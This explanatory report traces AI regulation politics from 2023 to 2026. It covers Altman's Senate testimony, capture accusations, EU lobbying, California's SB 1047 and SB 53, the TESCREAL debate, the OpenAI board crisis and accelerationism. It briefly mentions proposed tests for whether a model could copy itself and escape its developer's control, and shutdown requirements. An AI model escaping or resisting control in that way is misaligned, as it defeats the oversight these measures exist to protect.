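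The burden is uneven because much of the cost is the same for every company. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would take up 0.5% of the budget of a company spending $1 billion on AI, but half the budget of one spending $10 million. Developers of open models also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and alter them. The developers then cannot monitor how people use the models or switch them off. A law that requires either would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, even if it doesn't mention open models.

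*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. The technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise their own ignorance look for expertise, and the dominant companies supply it.

### Altman asks for a licence

Sam Altman gave critics their main example on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) recommended that the government consider licensing or registering models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He went further in person, according to *Senate Hearing 118-037*. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass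 before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. Altman said he loved his current job, but OpenAI would happily recommend qualified people. Letting a company suggest its own regulators is close to what critics mean by regulatory capture.

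But Altman also asked the senators to spare his smaller rivals. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing power, though he would prefer one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman named the risks of falling behind China and of imposing burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't".

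This exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture but does not refute it. A start-up would need a licence as soon as it built something good enough to compete with the leading companies, which is when those companies would most want to stop it. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the leading edge had dangers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

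Altman was less alarming at the hearing than the critics' account suggests. His written testimony did not mention extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a remark Altman had made in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear.

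Marcus, a prominent critic of OpenAI, also supported a licensing agency. He warned the senators about capture, saying they might impose so many burdens that only big companies could bear them. IBM, a much older and larger company than OpenAI, opposed a new agency. Its representative, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. That approach tends to shift responsibility from the companies that build AI models to the businesses that use them.

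The law firm Pillsbury counted Senators Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Welch and Booker among the supporters of a federal agency. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quoted the remark and argued that the licensing plan was not ready. Outside Congress, BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported that some people disdained the idea while other AI experts applauded it. Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and one of the world's largest data-centre operators, proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. Congress created neither the agency nor the licences.

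### Baptists, bootleggers and open models

Three weeks after Altman testified, Marc Andreessen published an essay that made the capture argument by comparison with Baptists and bootleggers. The comparison came from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Andreessen applied the idea to Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol altogether, as Fortune (2023) explained after he repeated the comparison on a podcast.

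In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that shut out competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win and get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), he wanted to let companies build AI as fast and aggressively as they liked but stop the wealthy ones from designing rules that only they could meet. Altman had also said he opposed regulatory capture, according to the same article.

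Yandle's theory does not require a conspiracy, since the two groups can help each other without meeting. That makes it more plausible than the claim that everyone who warns about AI is lying. But it does not show whether the Baptists are right, because a law can enrich bootleggers and still reduce drinking. The theory also applies to Andreessen, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and would gain if governments did not regulate them.

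Two computer scientists made similar accusations in October 2023. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. Hassabis rejected the accusation. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, so a company's sales campaign did not explain his warnings.

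Ng and LeCun had commercial interests of their own. Ng ran a fund that started AI companies, and LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models. Meta was also many times richer than OpenAI, so a licensing requirement sometimes threatened a much larger rival with a different product strategy.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but doubts that AI companies would be the main group to capture it. It argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for new barriers to competition in recent decades and have more often exploited existing rules. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, might have a stronger reason to influence the regulator.

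### What policy insiders reported

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who had watched the lobbying. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts in the United States, Britain and the EU. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They define capture as industry influence on a policy that results in harm to the public interest. Under this definition, a licensing law that Altman wanted would not count as capture if it made the public safer.

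The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. The table gives the six that came up most often.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer debate towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials and testify |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research or promote particular researchers |
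| Information management | 9 | Share or withhold what only they know |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to prestigious people |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists and coverage |

Agenda-setting ranked first, which supports the critics' case, since warning about extinction is one way to set an agenda. But most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought AI companies were not yet trying to do this because they had hardly begun to make money. Another thought the idea made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars, which already keeps out small rivals. A former congressional staff member described a milder version, in which a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory so that competitors have to pay for them too.

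Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample is small, and experts can misjudge motives they only observe from outside. RAND's ethics committee approved the study, so the study had a link to an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded. Wei and colleagues also doubted that some accusations of capture were sincere, and cited Andreessen and LeCun among those whose accusations seemed to serve their own interests.

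### Hearings dominated by promise

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings of a Senate subcommittee, starting with the one at which Altman appeared. She grouped the witnesses' statements by theme and found three ideas that industry promoted and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to build it before China did.

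Senators often dropped the companies' qualifications. Altman said OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change, but at a later hearing Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said a pause in development was not going to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

Leach's findings support the charge of hype better than the charge that companies used fear, because all three of her themes are reasons for light regulation and none is a warning. She writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 people. It classes eight of them solely as technology industry and gives five more some present or former tie to it. She also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limiting the power of AI companies, but at the first hearing Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should be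 able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence.

### Safety research as a way to avoid rules

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) reverse Andreessen's accusation, arguing that companies can use safety work to escape binding rules. The idea comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that programmers had designed file-sharing software to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge find something similar in privacy technology. In 2018 Google and Mastercard matched encrypted records to learn whether people who saw an advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google could argue that privacy law did not apply because encryption hid everyone's personal information, while still learning what its advertisers wanted to know.

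Their argument about AI safety concerns the tests that companies run on new models. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has become dangerous, and they describe the tests as rigorous, which makes the promise look sufficient. But when legislators propose compulsory testing, the companies answer that the science is too young for detailed laws. Everyone then agrees to fund more research on testing, partly with the companies' money, and the research lends further authority to the voluntary promises. OpenAI called the science "nascent" when the US government asked for comments in 2023, and Anthropic made the same point in a 2024 letter about a California bill.

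Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. The science is young, which is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. But their account fits the experts' fear of weak regulation, and critics can use it to check whether companies accept compulsory tests as the science matures.

A broader study of news coverage had similar findings. Researchers at four universities counted 249 instances of corporate influence around major AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they sorted these into 27 patterns already familiar from industries such as tobacco and oil. The most common justifications, which did not include fear of AI, were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest.

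### OpenAI in Brussels

The EU was the first place where the companies publicly asking for regulation faced an actual law. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system under the draft AI Act. A high-risk label would have brought strict duties on data, documentation and human oversight. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and reported it in June 2023. The Parliament's version of the Act, adopted that month, put lighter duties on general-purpose models than on high-risk systems.

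Eight days after asking the Senate to require licences for AI, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within two days. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's lobbying as one of many cases in which companies supported regulation in public but much less in private.

Altman's positions in Washington and Brussels were not strictly contradictory, because he had told the Senate that licences were for future systems approaching AGI, not existing ones. Someone who thought only future AI was dangerous would ask for that, but so would a company that wanted strict rules for future products and light rules for its current ones.

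Other companies wanted less regulation too. Google argued in 2021 that the Act should not cover open-source software, and the final law gave open-source developers partial exemptions. In late 2023 the French start-up Mistral, which published open models, opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments proposed self-regulation instead. Industry accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered that year, according to Wei and colleagues. The companies did not get everything they asked for. The final Act put extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

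When the EU later loosened its rules, Tech Policy Press blamed AI hype. It objected to a proposal to let companies train AI on sensitive data, because small companies would struggle to document their safeguards while dominant ones could go ahead. The weaker rule would thus give large firms an advantage without any appeal to fears of catastrophe.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. In its final form it covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. It also covered modified versions of these models if the modification cost more than $10 million.

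The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test each model before release, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a biological attack. Developers would also have had to maintain the ability to shut down every copy under their control, hire an independent auditor each year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. Wiener argued that the bill required the largest laboratories to do only what they had already promised.

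Because of the cost threshold, the bill would have placed no direct burden on an ordinary start-up. Opponents had a stronger argument about indirect effects. If someone downloaded an open model and altered it for less than $10 million, the original developer could still have been responsible for the result. That might have discouraged Meta from publishing its best models, which many start-ups and universities used for free. Ng, LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had invested, opposed the bill partly on these grounds. So did the AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, which asked for open-source exceptions.

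Most of the companies that had warned of catastrophe fought SB 1047, though they had good reason to welcome it if they wanted rules to burden their rivals. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Two of its former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, and "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. The AI Now Institute, which distrusts both the companies and their talk of existential risk, observed that much of the industry had fought even this narrow measure "with all their might".

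Anthropic took a middle position, asking Wiener in July to remove a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. He accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill outright, as did Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies.

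The most specific accusation of self-interest concerned Dan Hendrycks. The political arm of his Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was one of the bill's sponsors. In July 2024 Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched products for testing the safety of AI models. Critics pointed out that compulsory audits would create customers for it. Hendrycks said he would give up his shares, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their motives were equally pure. He had a real conflict of interest while he held the shares, and giving them up was the proper remedy. He also advised Musk's company xAI for a salary of one dollar a year.

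The bill passed both houses by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He complained that it overlooked smaller models and so might give the public a false sense of security. This was in effect an objection to the exemption that protected small developers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of academics, including Li, to propose something better. Wiener used their recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It applies to models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their safety policies, describe the risks of new models and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require audits or a shutdown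 capability.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fined repeat offenders up to $30 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, disputed this. A committee backed by AI investors later spent money to defeat his campaign for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

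The table compares what companies and investors had told the public about AI with what they did about California's two bills.

| Company or investor | Public position on catastrophe | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked for licences and signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or EU commitments instead |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the statement | Asked for weaker terms, then gave qualified approval | Endorsed |
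| Google | Hassabis signed the statement | Opposed | Did not endorse; trade groups it helps to fund opposed |
| Meta | LeCun dismissed the danger | Opposed | Lobbied against |
| xAI | Musk signed the pause letter | Musk supported | No prominent position |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen rejected the warnings | Opposed | Objected to states making such rules |

### Two kinds of capture, and mixed motives

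Critics use "capture" for two strategies that lead to opposite predictions about how companies will respond to binding laws. Companies that spread fear to keep out rivals would support strict binding rules, while those that do so to look responsible and keep regulation voluntary would praise regulation in general but resist particular laws.

Beyond the proposals of 2023, there is little evidence of the barrier strategy. Altman and Microsoft called for licensing, but no American government passed a licensing law, and OpenAI and Google opposed the California bill that would have come closest to one. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI was far larger than in 2023 and could have afforded a licence more easily.

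OpenAI's conduct fits the voluntary strategy much better. It asked for regulation in Washington, sought lighter duties in Brussels, and opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should act, though it showed little sign of doing so. Meta resisted many of the same rules without warning about extinction, so a company did not need fear to lobby against regulation. The warnings may even have hurt the companies that made them by giving Wiener a reason for his bill and a list of promises to write into it.

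Anthropic fits neither strategy neatly. It weakened SB 1047 and then cautiously approved of it, endorsed SB 53, and opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. Critics can reply that SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic already did, so endorsing it was the milder kind of self-interest that the former congressional staff member described. But a company that sincerely cared about safety would also have adopted those practices early and would want its competitors to follow them.

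Evidence about motive would be stronger if a company backed a rule that burdened it more than its rivals. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have bound xAI, but xAI was well behind OpenAI in 2024, and a law that slowed every large developer might have helped it catch up.

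## 2023–2024: Ideology, the OpenAI board crisis and the accelerationist reply

The lobbying disputes of 2023 left open why anyone was trying to build AGI. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru attributed this effort to beliefs older than any of the companies. They called these beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym of seven ideologies, and published their full argument in *First Monday* in April 2024, in the same special issue as the study by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they worked from the writings of leaders of the movement to build AGI, news reports on who had funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

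| Ideology | Central idea | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology | Julian Huxley, 1957; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespans can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More's Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon change the world faster than people can follow | Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 |
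| Cosmism | Uploaded minds and sentient machines should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; many members think AI matters most | Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning can show how money and careers do the most good | Toby Ord and William MacAskill, 2009 |
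| Longtermism | Protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority | Nick Bostrom's arithmetic of 2003; Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, 2019 |

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres begin their argument with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging people he thought fit to have more children, and later eugenicists also tried to stop the "unfit" from having any. California sterilised people by force from 1909 to 1979. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation and by personal choice.

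Transhumanism connects the two waves. Huxley named it and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres trace the rest of the connection mostly through people who moved between groups. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropian movement. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and supplied longtermism's figure of 10^58 possible future digital people, while Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community. In a June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compared these movements to suburbs that have sprawled into one another until nobody can find the borders.

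Gebru and Torres also argue that the prejudices of the first wave survived. In the 1990s Bostrom told the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023, though Torres thinks he never withdrew the claim. Bostrom's list of possible existential risks also included less intellectually gifted people outbreeding the rest. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scheme that scored members of the movement and deducted points from anyone with an average IQ of 100.

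Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects Gebru and Torres's evidence on funding. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. Demis Hassabis approached Thiel for money for DeepMind after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn invested too. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Goertzel co-edited. Gebru and Torres conclude that these people wanted AGI because they expected it to end disease, death and scarcity. The same people feared that it might kill everyone, and took that as a reason for the right people to build it first. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but considers the ideology "no less integral".

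The family tree is convincing for transhumanism and the three or four movements closest to it, but much weaker for effective altruism. Torres describes effective altruism as what happened when rationalists turned to ethics, but Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, to fight poverty, in the same year that Yudkowsky founded LessWrong. A movement's origins are also a poor guide to what its members believe now. Galton developed both eugenics and the statistics of correlation, and AI ethics researchers use those statistics to detect discrimination.

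The quotations about race and IQ are better evidence because they show what some influential people thought. But they come from a few individuals, and showing that such attitudes are "pervasive", as Gebru and Torres say, would require a comparison with other educated and mostly white professions.

These beliefs plainly mattered as a motive when AGI was an unfashionable idea with few backers. They explain less about the years after ChatGPT, when Microsoft had ordinary commercial reasons for reportedly investing $10 billion in OpenAI. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views, and their claim is about the people who set the goals and fund them.

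### Machines with a defined job

Gebru and Torres end with a recommendation that does not depend on the history. They argue that a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe because nobody can test it against its intended purpose, as engineers do with a bridge or a drug. Their example is Galactica, a Meta language model advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

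Gebru and Torres also describe the harms of building at this scale. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of abuse for OpenAI's filters. The builders of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, had not checked it well enough to find the child sexual abuse material in it. General systems can also draw investment away from specialised ones. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translated Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete. The large models were then poor at those languages. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools like Lesan's, each with a task that someone can specify and check.

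This is the most useful part of the paper, and it overlaps with what many AI safety researchers say. "Untestable" is too strong, because testers can look for a particular danger in a general model, such as help with biological weapons. But they cannot show that a model is safe in every use its customers will find for it. The harder objection is that people pay for general models because they can do jobs nobody specified in advance, and Gebru and Torres would have to persuade buyers or governments to give that up.

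### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan gave the fullest answer in June 2024 in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published by *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan starts by conceding that the label can help outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley no longer notice they are making. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths, yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the outsider to a medieval peasant who hears Republicans and Democrats argue and notices that both believe in elections and free speech.

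Brennan objects that Torres treats these background assumptions as beliefs that everyone in the conversation holds. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres encourages the confusion by defining "TESCREAList" inconsistently. Early in the *Truthdig* essay, the term means someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, but later it means anyone linked to more than one. MacAskill meets the looser definition simply by being an effective altruist and a longtermist, even though longtermism grew out of effective altruism.

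The label also groups people who are building AGI with people who want governments to stop them. Torres acknowledges this and calls them two extremes of one family with the same hopes for the future. One of Yudkowsky's answers partly supports that description. When someone asked him how many people might acceptably die to prevent AGI, he said that enough must survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". But knowing that the two sides share these hopes doesn't help a legislator decide whether to license AI laboratories or close them.

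Torres relies heavily on thought experiments to argue that the bundle is dangerous, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person could be better than trivially irritating a vast number of people. Brennan answers that moral philosophy is full of repugnant puzzles and that few people act on them. Effective altruists have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought AI harmless would treat that as an emergency, so Brennan too traces the quarrel to a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

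Brennan also admits that it is difficult to find a principled point at which to stop following an argument toward extreme conclusions. Torres therefore has good reason to worry, because the remaining safeguard is the good sense of whoever controls the money.

Brennan's closing attack works less well. Torres had once called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care. This is a good question for Torres, but in their paper, Torres and Gebru ask for better-defined machines, which is hardly a rejection of technology. Brennan deals mainly with Torres's essays and says little about the material on eugenics.

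Other critics of the thesis were blunter. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing from the left, called it a conspiracy theory that combines incompatible philosophies, according to *TESCREAL* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Others still use the thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, builds on it to argue that the humanity that the AI safety field promises to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people.

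### Five days at OpenAI

Torres counts Sam Altman as a TESCREAList, and other writers have applied the label to much of the board that dismissed him in November 2023. If both are right, the label cannot explain the conflict between them. Many people at the time preferred a narrower explanation, that effective altruists on the board had tried to stop AI.

OpenAI's founders had put a non-profit board in control to keep investors from taking charge. Holden Karnofsky, whose seat came with Open Philanthropy's grant, left the board in 2021. Three more directors left during 2023, reducing the board to six.

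| Director | Position | Known ties to effective altruism | Part in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | Dismissed, then reinstated |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair | None | Resigned in support of Altman |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None | Backed the dismissal, then called for it to be reversed |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None | Backed the dismissal; stayed on the new board |
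| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET | Former Open Philanthropy employee | Backed the dismissal; left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Former trustee of the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism | Backed the dismissal; left the board |

On 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman, giving him a few minutes' warning. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and offered no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor, then hired both men. By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and apologised. Besides loyalty, the staff had a financial motive, since investors were about to buy shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

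Altman was back by 22 November. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. That preparation made the employees' threat to leave believable.

### What the witnesses said

Because the board said little about why it had fired Altman, others supplied the reasons. Toner gave her account in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives had also sent the directors screenshots that they said showed him lying and manipulating people.

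Much more came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Toner testified that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", and that it began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, Newsday reported. Sutskever said he had been considering those concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted by Khaleej Times (2026). *The New Yorker* had reported that April on a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled, accusing Altman of misleading the board, particularly about safety.

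McCauley's testimony comes closest to the popular story. She told the court that the directors doubted whether they could trust Altman and whether they were really overseeing the company at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Altman disagreed with all four witnesses. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." A law firm that investigated had concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", though OpenAI reportedly never released a written report. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, which left the dispute over Altman's conduct unsettled. Musk owned a competitor, and his lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

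### Did effective altruism cause it?

Some facts favour the popular reading. Two of the four directors had ties to the movement, and the dismissal needed all four votes. During the crisis, the board also approached Anthropic about a deal that could have led to a merger, but Dario Amodei refused. A board that cared only about OpenAI's commercial value is unlikely to have considered such a deal.

But the complaints started with Sutskever and Murati, who worked with Altman every day. Neither they nor D'Angelo had known ties to effective altruism. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive, denied that a disagreement had led to the dismissal and was willing to keep commercialising OpenAI's products. The four directors who dismissed Altman had a majority only because three others had recently left. On the old board of nine, they would have needed a fifth vote.

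The evidence points to distrust of Altman as the main cause of his dismissal, though effective altruism helps to explain who was on the board and why two directors took safety so seriously. Two ordinary outside directors in the seats of Toner and McCauley might well have dismissed him too if they had received the same dossier from the chief scientist, since boards do remove executives whom they believe to be misleading them. They would probably have consulted Microsoft first and explained their decision better.

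The reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal is a better measure of effective altruism's power than the dismissal itself. Open Philanthropy had hoped a board seat would give it influence over OpenAI. But when directors with ties to the movement used the board's greatest power, employees and the largest investor forced them to reverse the decision within five days.

### The accelerationist creed

The board's opponents drew on an existing philosophy, effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", whose name is a play on effective altruism. It spread on Twitter from 2022, largely through anonymous accounts, the best known of which belonged to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its followers argue that life, markets and intelligence all grow by finding better ways to capture and use energy, that AI continues this process, and that people should speed it up. Even if the physics is right, the conclusion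 does not follow, because some natural processes, such as epidemics, should not be sped up.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) classes e/acc as one expression of a wider belief that technology drives history and solves problems better than anything else. Barkett found this belief outside accelerationism too, in the essays by Altman and Amodei, which present AGI as the next stage of a long historical progression and so make opposition look like a refusal to accept progress.

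Andreessen published the best-known accelerationist text, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023, a month before the crisis at OpenAI. He described a decades-long campaign of demoralisation against technology, and listed "existential risk" among its slogans, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". The manifesto thus treated both AI safety and AI ethics as enemies, although researchers in the two fields were accusing each other of bad faith at the time.

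DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgement that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. The two camps still disagree about whether to slow AI development. In a passage quoted by Belsunces Gonçalves, Andreessen wrote that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called the resulting deaths "a form of murder".

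Belsunces Gonçalves treats this as a longtermist argument, but it works just as well for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths. An AI that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people. Counting only people now living, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of that outcome by more than 0.75 percentage points. It is reasonable to doubt that a year of extra safety work could achieve so much. Andreessen avoids the calculation by holding that the danger is negligible, which the people he accuses of murder dispute.

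## 2024–2026: The race to AGI as a case for state support and light regulation

Marc Andreessen wanted AI to be developed quickly because he thought it was safe. From 2024, a second argument for speed spread through Washington, one that does not assume AI is safe. According to this argument, AGI will arrive within a few years and the first country to have it will dominate the others, so governments should help their own companies build it quickly. Someone who thinks AGI might kill everyone can accept this argument as readily as Andreessen can if they are even more afraid of China building it first.

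### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024, in a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. He had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and then on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI dismissed him that spring, as Dubach recounts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Axios' summary of the essay, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), mentioned his roots in effective altruism. He launched a fund to invest in AGI, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he stood to profit if others came to share his forecast.

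Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", because billions of automated scientists would do a century of military research in under ten years. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991. The two armies were of similar size, but the American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, lost 292 soldiers and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage.

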